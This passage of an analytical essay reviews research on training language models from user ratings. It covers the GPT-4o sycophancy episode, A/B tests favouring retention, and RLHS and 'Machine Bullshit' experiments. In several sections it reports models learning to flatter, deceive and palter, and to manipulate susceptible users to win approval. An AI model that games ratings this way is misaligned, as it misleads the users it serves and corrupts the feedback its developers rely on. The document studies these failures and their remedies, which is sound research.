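$$R_{\text{honest}} = 1 - 0.5w, \qquad R_{\text{flattering}} = 0.8 + 0.1w.$$

The flattering answer scores higher overall once $w$ exceeds one third, even though the primary signal still favours the honest answer as strongly as before.

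We can't be sure that the thumbs data caused the problem. OpenAI wrote only that each change may have contributed, and it called this an early assessment. Hill and Valentino-DeVries later reported a firmer conclusion from inside the company, that the training had put too much weight on exchanges users liked. Neither account describes the most direct test, which would be to remove the thumbs data and leave everything else in place.

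Before the release, the model did well on standard test questions, and users in the A/B test liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model.

OpenAI later promised to treat personality and behaviour problems as possible reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release checks, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try new versions early.

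The episode is weaker evidence of impatience than it may seem. The people who complained after the release may never have taken part in the A/B test, and the person with the cereal cafe was trying to catch the model out. Nobody has reported that users gave a flattering answer a thumbs-up and later regretted it. The company eventually disagreed with the users in the test, but those users may have misjudged the answers or just liked being flattered.

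### Return visits and the choice of a version

The April update did well on return visits as well as thumbs ratings, so neither measure revealed its problems. Return visits might be expected to reveal what thumbs ratings don't, because in Kleinberg and colleagues' browsing model people return only if they expect a visit to be worth it.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries of the Times report, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, that daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure at the company by April 2025. Engineers had made many versions of the update and A/B tested the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. Users preferred the responses of one version, called HH internally, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going, but OpenAI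 released it.

So measuring satisfaction over a longer period doesn't necessarily correct for flattery. If people wrongly believe that an assistant gives them good advice, they will keep coming back, as the naive user in the browsing model keeps returning to a feed that harms her.

The forum post *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them* argues that A/B tests can train a model to retain users even if retention isn't part of its reward. Changes to the model are kept if they improve the company's metrics in these tests, just as reinforcement learning keeps changes that improve the reward. This process can favour retention even if the people making the changes don't intend to increase it.

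Suppose a company tests five versions that differ at random in how flattering they are, and flattery has a correlation of 0.5 with the test score. If both follow a bell curve, the winner will on average be about 0.6 standard deviations more flattering than the average version. After five rounds, each starting from the previous winner, the total increase would be nearly 3 standard deviations. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. However, this kind of selection is much coarser than training on individual ratings, and it also favours useful changes.

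Restoring the previous version may not have removed the sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that OpenAI went back to a version from late March, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the last couple of updates were too sycophantic. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating, and some users found it cold. In October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

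OpenAI told the Times that it aims for "healthy engagement" and tracks return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. That may be true of most visits. But OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a month-long study that recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more, but in either case high use wasn't a sign that they were doing well.

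In December 2025, Altman told staff to pause side projects for eight weeks and concentrate on improving ChatGPT, according to *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025). He also wanted "better use of user signals" and the top spot on LM Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by which of two answers users prefer, according to Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, which cites the Wall Street Journal's reporting. Tangermann takes this to mean more engagement at the risk of more sycophancy. But "better use of user signals" could just as well include using complaints to fix mistakes. These disclosures also all concern a single company.

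### Training on simulated users

Researchers had seen this danger in experiments before the GPT-4o update. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used reinforcement learning to train language models on the approval of simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get good ratings. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

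Training on ratings can teach a model to manipulate only the users who are susceptible to it. Suppose honest answers please 60 per cent of all users, while manipulative answers please 90 per cent of the susceptible 2 per cent but only 30 per cent of everyone else. A model that manipulates everyone earns approval 31.2 per cent of the time, far less than an honest model. If it manipulates only the susceptible users, its approval rises to 60.6 per cent, slightly above the honest model's. Training rewards even this small gain, as long as something in the conversation distinguishes the two groups.

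The same arithmetic makes the problem hard to find in an A/B test. The average rises by 0.6 percentage points, which looks like a small general improvement, and a tester who isn't susceptible will see nothing wrong.

These experiments used models from 2024 and artificial users whose susceptibility was part of the design. They therefore show what training does with ratings that a model can manipulate, but provide little evidence of how many real people would give such ratings. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report two relevant figures. After the release of GPT-5, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be 560,000 people. Mental health professionals told the Times that people prone to delusional thinking, who may be among the most vulnerable to constant validation, could make up 5 to 15 per cent of the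 population. Both figures suggest that a small percentage can be a great many people, though neither measures susceptibility to manipulation.

### What Claude users approved of

Sharma, McCain and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, studied real conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude. They looked for conversations that could leave people "disempowered" by leading them to believe something false, adopt value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their own values. For example, Claude might confirm a user's suspicion that her colleagues are conspiring against her, tell her that her partner is a narcissist, or write her a break-up message that she sends unchanged.

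To find out how common this is, the researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. One version of Claude filtered out barely relevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the risks in the rest from "none" to "severe". Its ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time. A severe risk of false beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, and severe risks of the other two kinds were rarer. Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software.

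They then applied the same method to a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The table shows how the share of thumbs-up compared with the average for all rated conversations.

| What was at stake | Moderate or severe risk | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Above average | Above average |
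| Value judgements | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | Above average | Well below average |

Users therefore tended to approve of the risky conversations, except those with signs that they had already acted on advice or adopted a judgement that wasn't their own. In the larger, unrated set, some people who had sent messages drafted by Claude came back to say they regretted it instantly or should have trusted their intuition.

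The table compares different conversations, and no user in it rates the same advice twice, so it can't show that people enjoy advice at first and regret it later. The researchers also identified harmful actions partly by looking for regret. Someone who has just told Claude that its message ruined her evening will probably not give the conversation a thumbs-up, so the low approval results partly from the method. Still, the table suggests that ratings can reflect bad consequences when people learn of them before they rate.

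Ratings stayed high where people had adopted false beliefs. Most of these people still believed what Claude had confirmed, and some had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of it. Asking them for a rating later would not help unless they had found out by then that they were wrong.

Approval might also be high because people who ask for personal advice are more generous raters than people who ask about code. Sharma and colleagues checked this and found the same pattern across all subject areas. They couldn't check how the same person would have rated a different answer. A risky conversation also isn't necessarily harmful, since someone who asks for help with a difficult message may get the help she wanted.

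The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe risks rose over the year. The increase roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but it was gradual. The data don't show whether training on approval had made Claude worse, users had become more willing to confide in Claude, or the people who give ratings had changed.

### From users' approval to a reward model

High approval of disempowering answers does harm through training only if the reward model also scores those answers highly. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to invite disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used the reward model to select the best answer from samples of different sizes. The selected answer reflects the reward model's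 preferences more strongly when the sample is larger.

The share of disempowering answers changed little when the reward model picked from larger samples. The thumbs data would suggest a preference for such answers, but this reward model neither favored nor penalized them much. A selector that avoided disempowering answers whenever it could showed that better ones were often available.

This result is somewhat reassuring about a reward model with several aims. It is weaker evidence of what would happen if a company added a strong reward for thumbs-up, as OpenAI did in April 2025. The artificial conversations weren't typical of real use, and Claude itself judged which answers were disempowering.

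### Flattering advice about a conflict

The experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compare flattering and less flattering answers for people in similar situations, which the thumbs data do not. Either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic assistant advised participants about a conflict with another person. Those who had the sycophantic assistant rated its answers higher, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again. They were also less willing to take steps to repair the conflict.

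An exploratory analysis suggests this was because the sycophantic answers mentioned the other person less often and were less likely to consider that person's point of view. A participant could therefore become more confident that she was right without having heard the best argument against her.

Developers who trained on these ratings would reward the assistant that made people less willing to make up. That doesn't prove that the participants were worse off. The experiments measured what people intended to do, which may differ from what they did later, and some participants may have had good reason not to apologise. An unrepaired quarrel also hurts the other person, who doesn't rate the advice.

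Participants' answers about quality and future use help narrow down why they liked the sycophantic assistant. They called its advice better, which they would have had no reason to do if they were knowingly accepting flattery for pleasure. They also planned to return to it, whereas a present-biased person choosing in advance should want the more honest assistant for her next visit. Their plans fit a false belief about the assistant's quality, or a lasting taste for its manner, better than they fit impatience. The evidence isn't conclusive, because people who have just been praised may still be influenced by the praise when they say what they will do next.

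### Complaints that models can't replace

Given these problems, a developer might prefer to ignore users and let another AI model judge the answers, but this would lose some of the information in users' feedback. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) tested whether users' comments help a model correct its answers.

They first inserted errors into good answers, for instance by swapping cause and effect or deleting an essential detail, and asked models to improve the results. A small model, Qwen3-8B, fixed 43 per cent of the errors unaided and 78 per cent with simulated user feedback. A larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, fixed 86 per cent unaided and 96 per cent with feedback. With complaints taken from real conversations, the small model's success rate rose from 26 to 53 per cent and the larger model's from 70 to 89 per cent.

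The results for inserted errors are more reliable. For the real complaints, an AI judge checked whether the new answer did what the user had asked, which favors a model that has read the complaint. The judge's verdicts also agreed only weakly with a human's on the real complaints, but closely on the inserted errors.

The researchers then took the cases in which only the model with feedback had fixed the problem and asked an AI judge to choose between the two answers. With real complaints, the judge picked the corrected answer in only 34 per cent of cases for the larger model and 54 per cent for the small one. Models seem to have trouble recognizing faults they couldn't have fixed themselves, which makes them a poor substitute for users who can recognize those faults.

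This is consistent with the evidence about flattery, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues excluded positive feedback. A complaint that a program crashes usually points to a real fault, while praise may mean only that an answer was pleasant. OpenAI had also found thumbs-down ratings useful because they usually mean that something has gone wrong. Complaints still need sorting, because some apply only to the person who made them. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should have been vegan, the assistant shouldn't conclude that everyone wants vegan pasta. An AI filter judged that slightly less than half of the complaints should apply to all users. The study also tested whether feedback improves a single answer, which is easier than training a model on that feedback.

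Kongsilp did train models on simulated users' reactions, nightly for up to a year of simulated time. In a shopping task, where the users could see what the assistant had bought, learning from reactions sometimes worked. One version of the program that interpreted reactions counted polite resignation as success, and three of the five assistants that relied on it collapsed. A stricter version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, it kept four of five assistants close to the level reached by training on true outcomes. They had lost this advantage by day 60, as clear verdicts had given them too few examples to learn from.

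In a customer-service task, customers couldn't see whether the assistant had done what they asked. The reader interpreted their reactions correctly, but 80 per cent of the examples it chose for training were failures for which the customer had thanked the assistant. In the shopping task, runs with a larger share of failures among their training examples tended to have worse final performance (a correlation of −0.81 across 97 runs).

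The customers in this example thanked the assistant because they wrongly thought it had succeeded, not because they were impatient. They would have said the same however calmly someone had asked them. The models are very small and the situations are scripted, but they isolate the effect of false belief, which data from real users can't do. The results also suggest that ratings should be more reliable for code, which fails visibly, than for advice about a marriage.

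### Impatience, false belief or taste

A thumbs-up for a flattering answer is compatible with all three explanations, and also with a user who clicked without thinking. To separate the three, we would need to ask the same person at different times. Here is how someone might respond if offered a choice between a flattering assistant and a candid one:

| Why she likes flattery | Choice in advance | Rating in the moment | Rating once she knows the outcome |
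|---|---|---|---|
| Present bias | Candid | Flattering | Candid |
| False belief that it is better advice | Flattering | Flattering | Candid |
| Settled taste for it | Flattering | Flattering | Flattering |

OpenAI's thumbs data and A/B ratings fill in only the middle column. The regretful Claude users partly fill in the last column, which separates a settled taste from the other two explanations but doesn't separate present bias from false belief. One user wrote that she should have listened to her own intuition. She may have ignored her doubts to avoid the effort of writing her own message, which would look like present bias. Or she may have trusted Claude's judgement over her own and found out that it was wrong, which would look like false belief.

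Some users probably have a settled taste for warmth. The people who found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend had used both models and still missed GPT-4o. That isn't proof, since they may have thought GPT-4o gave them better advice, or missed a habit more than a friend.

Nobody seems to have filled in the first column, but OpenAI may already have data that could help. ChatGPT now lets customers choose a personality, such as "candid" or "friendly", before a conversation starts. Someone who chooses "candid" but repeatedly gives flattering answers a thumbs-up would be behaving much like a person who sets a screen-time limit and then extends it. If most people who reward flattery also choose "friendly" in advance, impatience would explain little of their behavior, and developers would have to find out whether those people know what they are getting.

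## Does asking for feedback in hindsight fix the problem?

Asking for feedback in hindsight can correct ratings based on false expectations, at least when the outcome comes quickly and is easy to check. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that shopping assistants trained on ratings from the end of a conversation learned to lie about the products. The assistants were much more truthful, and customers made better purchases, when the training used ratings that customers gave after finding out what they had bought.

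These experiments don't test whether hindsight also helps against present bias. The method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, uses a language model to simulate outcomes during training, so the experiments avoid the practical problems of waiting for real ones.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

How good a piece of advice is usually depends on what happens after someone acts on it. If she rates the advice before then, her rating includes a prediction. Liang and colleagues call the utility she expects the foresight value, and compare it with a hindsight value that doesn't depend on her own predictions:

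$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}\,[U(s)], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim m}\,[U(s)].$$

Here $s$ is the state of the world, such as which features a television has, and $U$ is the utility of what she does afterward. Her beliefs after the conversation are $b$, and $m$ is the prediction of a separate simulator, which the paper calls a world model. In both formulas, her later choices depend on the assistant's advice. An assistant can raise the foresight value by helping her choose better or by making her more optimistic, but only better choices raise the hindsight value.

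Suppose a buyer needs a television with 8K resolution and none of the three on offer has it. A suitable set would be worth 1 to her, an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. If the assistant falsely claims that one of the sets is 8K and she is 95 per cent sure of it, she expects 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 from buying it. If the assistant tells her the truth, she buys nothing and expects 0. Training on her expectations therefore rewards the lie. Once she learns that the set isn't 8K, the lie scores −1 and the truth scores 0.

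The simulator can be another language model, or even a second copy of the assistant, as long as it doesn't see the conversation when it predicts how a purchase will turn out. A lie may then persuade the buyer, but it can't make the simulator's prediction about the television more favourable. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator can therefore make mistakes without giving the assistant an incentive to distort the facts. If the simulator wrongly reported 20 per cent of unsuitable sets as 8K, the lie would earn 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, which is still worse than the truth.

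This protection has limits. If the simulator were wrong about these sets more than half the time, training would reward lying. Training could also teach the assistant to recommend whatever the simulator overrates, since the assistant still influences what people buy. And in the full method, the evaluator considers the conversation as well as the outcome, so a charming assistant might still get a better rating than it deserves.

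### How much of the future an evaluator needs to see

An appendix to the paper works out how much an evaluator can miss by seeing only part of what happens. Total utility is a sum of rewards over time, with each step discounted by the same factor $\gamma$. Suppose the evaluator sees $N$ steps after the conversation, and every reward lies between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$. Leaving out the later steps then changes the difference in utility between two assistants by at most

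$$\varepsilon = \frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is 9 when $N = 0$, about 1.1 when $N = 20$ and about 0.05 when $N = 50$. The paper treats ordinary RLHF as the case $N = 0$. Total utility can differ by at most 10, so a limit of 9 guarantees almost nothing.

The paper's Theorem 1 applies this to an evaluator who compares two outcomes. If the first is truly better by $\Delta$, the probability that she prefers it lies between

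$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\kappa(\Delta-\varepsilon)}} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1}{1+e^{-\kappa(\Delta+\varepsilon)}},$$

where $\kappa$ describes how reliably she picks the better outcome. (The paper calls it $\beta$, but it has nothing to do with present bias.) As $N$ grows, $\varepsilon$ shrinks and her feedback approaches that of someone who could see the whole future.

The theorem requires bounded rewards, steady discounting and two outcomes that start from the same information. It allows the evaluator to make random errors but not systematic ones. It covers only the part of the future she doesn't see and doesn't guarantee that the part she does see is accurate, so showing her more of a bad simulation wouldn't improve her feedback.

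### Training the shopping assistants

In the main experiments, the language model Llama-3.1-70B played the customers. Each customer had one requirement, such as 8K resolution, and a choice of three products. The assistant could see all of each product's features, but the customer had to ask about them.

The customer visited two shops that offered the same products, talked to each shop's assistant, and decided each time whether to buy. For RLHF, she then said which shop had served her better. For RLHS, she made the same comparison after the simulator told her whether her purchase met the requirement. Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 such comparisons for each task and used them to train two small language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B.

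They scored each decision by what the customer ended up with. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. A suitable product's score was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price she paid. In one example, two 8K televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, so the cheaper one scored 1 and the more expensive one scored 0.77.

As RLHF training continued, customers' satisfaction rose while their utility fell. The table shows the final results for Llama-2-7B trained with PPO, a method in which the model keeps writing new answers and a reward model scores them.

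| Feedback used in training | Average rating (−1 to 1) | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, simulated by Llama-3.1-70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Only unsuitable purchases score below zero, so an average of −0.71 means at least 71 per cent of the customers bought something that didn't meet their requirement. Yet they were almost perfectly satisfied. In the last row, a much smaller model gave most of the benefit, which supports the claim that the simulator needn't be very accurate.

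Immediate feedback did less damage under DPO, which trains on the recorded comparisons without generating new answers. Utility fell to −0.51, compared with −0.71 under PPO. We would expect this if the ratings are the problem, because PPO gives a model more opportunity to find answers that exploit them.

The pattern was similar for assistants that recommended restaurants and online courses. Training on shopping alone also slightly affected results on unrelated tests of truthfulness. On one set of tests for made-up information, Llama-3-8B's average accuracy was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after RLHF and 0.50 after RLHS.

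Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026) published *RLHS* in the findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics' annual conference. The abstract is almost unchanged from the 2025 version and describes the same three tasks, training methods and benchmarks. The figures here come from the 2025 version.

### What the assistant learned

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined the lies more closely by comparing Llama-3-8B's claims about a feature before and after RLHF. The cheapest product either had the feature, lacked it, or had no information listed about it.

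| What the assistant could see | Claimed the feature before RLHF | Claimed it after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

When the assistant said a product had the feature, the product was listed with it about 73 per cent of the time before training and about 39 per cent after. The three cases were equally common in this test, so after training these claims were only slightly more accurate than chance. The assistant's answers to multiple-choice questions suggested that it still had the right information but was less likely to report it.

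The same study also looked for paltering, which means misleading someone with literally true statements, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its high risks. After RLHF, paltering was the tactic most strongly associated with bad purchases, reducing a customer's utility by an estimated 0.89, compared with 0.49 before. Another AI model identified these tactics, and people given the same task often disagreed with one another, so these estimates are less certain than the figures for false claims.

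Hindsight feedback should help against paltering, because a customer who buys the wrong thing will be disappointed even if every statement was true. But she can only penalise an omission if she finds out about it. Liang and colleagues show this with a customer who needs a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two of the three dishwashers have them, at $770 and $950. The assistant trained on hindsight tells her that only the $950 one does, and she buys it. Under "partial" hindsight, which most of the experiments used, she learns that her dishwasher has the right racks but not that she could have saved $180, so she is satisfied.

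"Oracle" hindsight, which shows her full information about every option, would expose the omission. Real customers rarely get that much. Someone who takes an assistant's advice to leave a job sees how leaving turned out, but not what would have happened if she had stayed.

### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues then tested the assistants on 200 people in the United States. They chose ten shopping scenarios and had ten people use each assistant in each scenario. Participants received a requirement, asked about the products, decided whether to buy one and rated the assistant. Buyers then found out whether their product met the requirement. Everyone rated the assistant again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

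| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback (RLHF) | Trained on hindsight (RLHS) |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A company that compared these assistants by immediate ratings would have found no clear difference between them, even though one left its customers worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. Immediate ratings were correlated with utility for the RLHS assistant, so people could tell to some extent how well it had served them, but there was no clear correlation for the RLHF assistant.

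The differences in the last three rows are too large to be due to chance in the choice of participants, but there were only ten scenarios. The assistants' replies were written in advance, so everyone who asked the same assistant the same question in a scenario got the same answer. Ten people misled by one false claim provide less evidence than ten separate false claims would. Participants also couldn't press the assistant for details or ask where its information came from, as a suspicious customer might.

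The stakes were low as well. Participants earned $1.10 for about five minutes and didn't pay for the products. The researchers had told them what they needed, so the second rating mostly measures how people react to learning they failed an assigned task. Someone who had spent $1,000 of her own money might be angrier, but she might also have checked the specifications first.

The people in this study tested the finished assistants but didn't provide the training data. To check that the simulated customers were realistic, Liang and colleagues asked 30 people about each of ten training scenarios. The model's preferred shop matched the majority's in all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95 per cent of the time. This is encouraging, but ten scenarios are too few for a precise estimate. A model that matched the majority in only 75 per cent of all scenarios would still match it in all ten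 about 6 per cent of the time. A majority vote also hides disagreement among the 30 people.

There seem to be no independent replications of RLHS as of October 2026. *Machine Bullshit* shares four authors and trained models with RLHS, so it adds detail about the harm from immediate feedback but doesn't retest the remedy. Kongsilp's simulations, in which customers thanked an assistant for work it hadn't done, provide independent support for the mechanism.

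### False expectations and present bias

In the shopping task, customers hold a false belief about a product, but they want the same thing before, during and after the purchase. The model also discounts the future at a steady rate. None of the customers has present bias, so the results can't show whether feedback in hindsight would help people who have it.

In the earlier example of watching clips, simulating the next morning would correct the user who underestimates how tired she will be. The present-biased user would learn nothing new from it, so her rating that evening would stay the same.

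A separate evaluator might help her, because someone who isn't tempted by the clips could give full weight to both the pleasure and the tiredness. Asking the user herself the next morning might also help, since the temptation would be over, though her memory of the evening could be distorted in other ways. Either improvement would come from changing who judges or when, not from the information in the simulation. An experiment on present bias would need to vary the evaluator, the timing and the information separately.

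The shopping task also makes hindsight unusually easy. A television's resolution is fixed before the customer buys it, so someone with the product list could catch the false claim without simulating anything. Simulation should be more useful when the outcome depends on future events, but it is also harder. If an assistant drafts a message to a user's estranged sister, for example, the simulator has to predict how the sister will react. If the simulator and the assistant learned from similar text, they may both overestimate how well she will take it, and the evaluator would see a simulated reconciliation that doesn't happen in real life.

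Liang and colleagues acknowledge that simple simulations may not capture complex processes with many stages. They also note that people can value the same outcome differently, and suggest personalizing the simulations. Personalization would bring back part of the original difficulty, because the system would first have to learn what each person values.

### Learning from the user's next message

Users sometimes report consequences without being asked. Someone who runs a program an assistant wrote may come back a minute later with an error message. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) developed a way to train on these follow-up messages without first turning them into ratings.

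Their method uses the model's own ability to correct itself. After the user replies, the model calculates how likely it would have been to write each word of its answer if it had seen the reply in advance. The training signal for word $i$ is

$$A_i = \log \frac{P(\text{word}_i \mid \text{conversation and reply})}{P(\text{word}_i \mid \text{conversation})}.$$

Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence, and complains that she wanted only one word. If the complaint reduces the probability of one of the extra words (strictly, a token, which can be part of a word) from 0.5 to 0.1, the signal is $\log(0.1/0.5) \approx -1.6$, and training makes that word less likely next time. If she changes the subject instead, the probabilities hardly change and the model learns little.

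Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on about 50,000 exchanges from 14,000 real conversations. It improved slightly on several tests. In one, an AI judge preferred its answers to a reference model's 51.9 per cent of the time, up from 49.3. The conversations came from a collection chosen because it contained feedback. Training on randomly selected conversations gave smaller gains, and the score on hard maths and coding questions fell slightly, from 14.0 to 13.4 per cent.

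The method can also adapt to one person. After 200 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, a smaller model's answers beat those of its original version more than 95 per cent of the time. When the user's preferences reversed, the model soon adapted to the new ones.

These tests measure whether answers suit users, not whether things turn out well for them. The method's hindsight comes only from the user's next message. A customer who believes the assistant's lie that a television is 8K will reply with thanks and an order, and the method could then reinforce the lie. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that replies may reward evasive or misleading answers, and that their method can't by itself separate good signals from bad ones.

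Useful feedback is also fairly rare in users' replies. *WildReward* (2026) examined 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. About 82 per cent gave no explicit feedback, 17 per cent were negative and about 1 per cent were positive. Most of the messages without feedback were new requests unrelated to the previous answer. Some complaints were unjustified, as when a user objected to a correct refusal.

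A complaint may show that something went wrong but not what. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) therefore distinguishes users who repeat a request with some guidance from those who just repeat it. Guidance is more useful because a model can use it to rewrite the answer and learn from the improved version. In that paper, these rewrites produced the largest gains. But many users struggle to give such guidance. One participant in Sharma and colleagues' *Feedback by Design* sometimes knew what she wanted but couldn't phrase it in a way the model understood.

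People's reasons for talking to a model also matter. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) compares WildChat with conversations from a site where people test models against each other. The test conversations are shorter and contain more odd or poorly defined tasks. Someone testing a model has no plans that depend on its answer, so she has no outcome to report in her follow-up.

### Asking people weeks later

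The most direct way to get hindsight feedback is to wait and then ask the user. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, did this with 2,302 people in the United Kingdom. Most participants spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies or interests. About 95 per cent answered a second survey two to three weeks later.

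Three quarters of those who had discussed a problem reported following the assistant's advice, but by the second survey their well-being was no different from the control group's. Right after the conversation it had been slightly worse, by 0.09 on the study's scale, perhaps because talking about problems is less pleasant than talking about hobbies.

Training an assistant on people's mood right after a conversation would reward it for avoiding their problems. Waiting a few weeks to ask would remove that mistake, but delayed answers can also mislead. When Luettgau and colleagues asked whether the advice had made people feel better, those who had followed it answered about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who hadn't. The gap was just as large for suggestions about hobbies.

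A developer who looked only at people with problems might conclude that the advice had worked. The control group suggests other explanations. People who follow advice may already be more motivated to improve their lives, or they may report more improvement because they think the researchers expect it. Participants also reported their own behaviour, so some may have said they followed advice when they hadn't.

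This study didn't train an assistant on the delayed answers, and it covered only one conversation per person. A month-long study, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), looked at repeated use. Assistants that tried to build a relationship made people feel better during conversations than assistants that avoided doing so. The advantage shrank over repeated conversations, and people's psychological and social health didn't improve. Measuring only mood after the first conversation would have made the relationship-building assistants look like the better choice.

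### The costs of waiting

An earlier workshop version of *RLHS* presented the theory in terms of delaying human feedback. Simulating outcomes avoids the delay, and no real person has to live with the results of bad advice for an assistant to learn from them. Developers who want to use real outcomes instead face several problems.

Waiting for feedback slows down learning. OpenAI made about five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, or about one every ten weeks. Waiting three weeks for feedback would take up almost a third of the time between updates, and waiting two months would take up most of it. By then, the feedback might be about a version that people no longer used.

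Recommender systems can reduce this delay by combining early signals with later ones. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, 2025) describes an algorithm for finding podcasts that people will keep listening to for two months. It starts with a prediction for each show and updates it as evidence comes in. In an invented example, 20 per cent of new shows become lasting favourites. Listeners return in the first week for 80 per cent of those shows and 30 per cent of the others. If listeners return to a show in its first week, the chance that it will last rises from 20 to 40 per cent. If the same rates apply in the second week and listeners return again, the chance rises to 64 per cent. The algorithm can therefore start recommending promising shows well before the two months are over.

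In tests on podcast recommendations, the method in an earlier version of *Impatient Bandits* (2023) did substantially better than either relying on short-term signals or waiting for the full result. But its long-term goal was still engagement, and someone can listen to a podcast for two months and wish she hadn't. The method could in principle predict later satisfaction instead, as long as early signals continued to predict it. An assistant that learned to flatter might make those signals unreliable by producing the same early enthusiasm without the later satisfaction.

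Late outcomes are also hard to trace to a particular answer. A person may ask an assistant dozens of questions about a job search, talk to friends, and then get a job because a competitor dropped out. *From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses hindsight to connect outcomes to earlier actions when training AI agents on long tasks. Those agents' actions are all on record, whereas most of what affects a person's job search happens outside the chat.

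Random assignment can isolate an assistant's effect, but detecting a small effect takes many people. Suppose a better version raises the share of users with a good outcome from 50 to 52 per cent. A developer would need about 9,800 people per version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If the same change raised immediate approval from 50 to 60 per cent, about 390 people per version would be enough. Comparing the two versions still wouldn't show which answers made the difference.

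With simulation, a developer can start from the same situation, change only the assistant's answer, and compare what follows, which is impossible with a real person. The comparison is only as accurate as the simulator, so developers still need to check it against some real outcomes.

Finally, some users never come back to say what happened. Participants in Sharma and colleagues' *Feedback by Design* said that when a conversation goes badly enough, they just start a new one. In Gebreegziabher and colleagues' study of delayed ratings, only 39 per cent of the conversations had a follow-up. If 40 per cent of users answer a delayed survey, three quarters of them are satisfied, and nothing is known about the rest, the share of all users who are satisfied could be anywhere from 30 to 90 per cent.

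A higher response rate would narrow this range, but surveying more users at the same rate would not. Luettgau and colleagues lost only about 5 per cent of their participants between the two surveys, so the same calculation would give a range of about 5 percentage points. A developer could pay a small random sample of users to answer later, instead of inviting everyone and hearing mainly from those who still use the assistant.

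## Can a system infer reflective preferences from behaviour?

A system can estimate people's reflective preferences from their behaviour, but only if its designers assume something about how choices depart from those preferences. Different assumptions give different estimates from the same records. Researchers have proposed using the timing of return visits, the gap between what people choose and how they rate it, and a few trusted signals that help interpret the rest. Most of the evidence for these methods comes from simulations built to satisfy the methods' assumptions.

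### Working backwards from a biased choice

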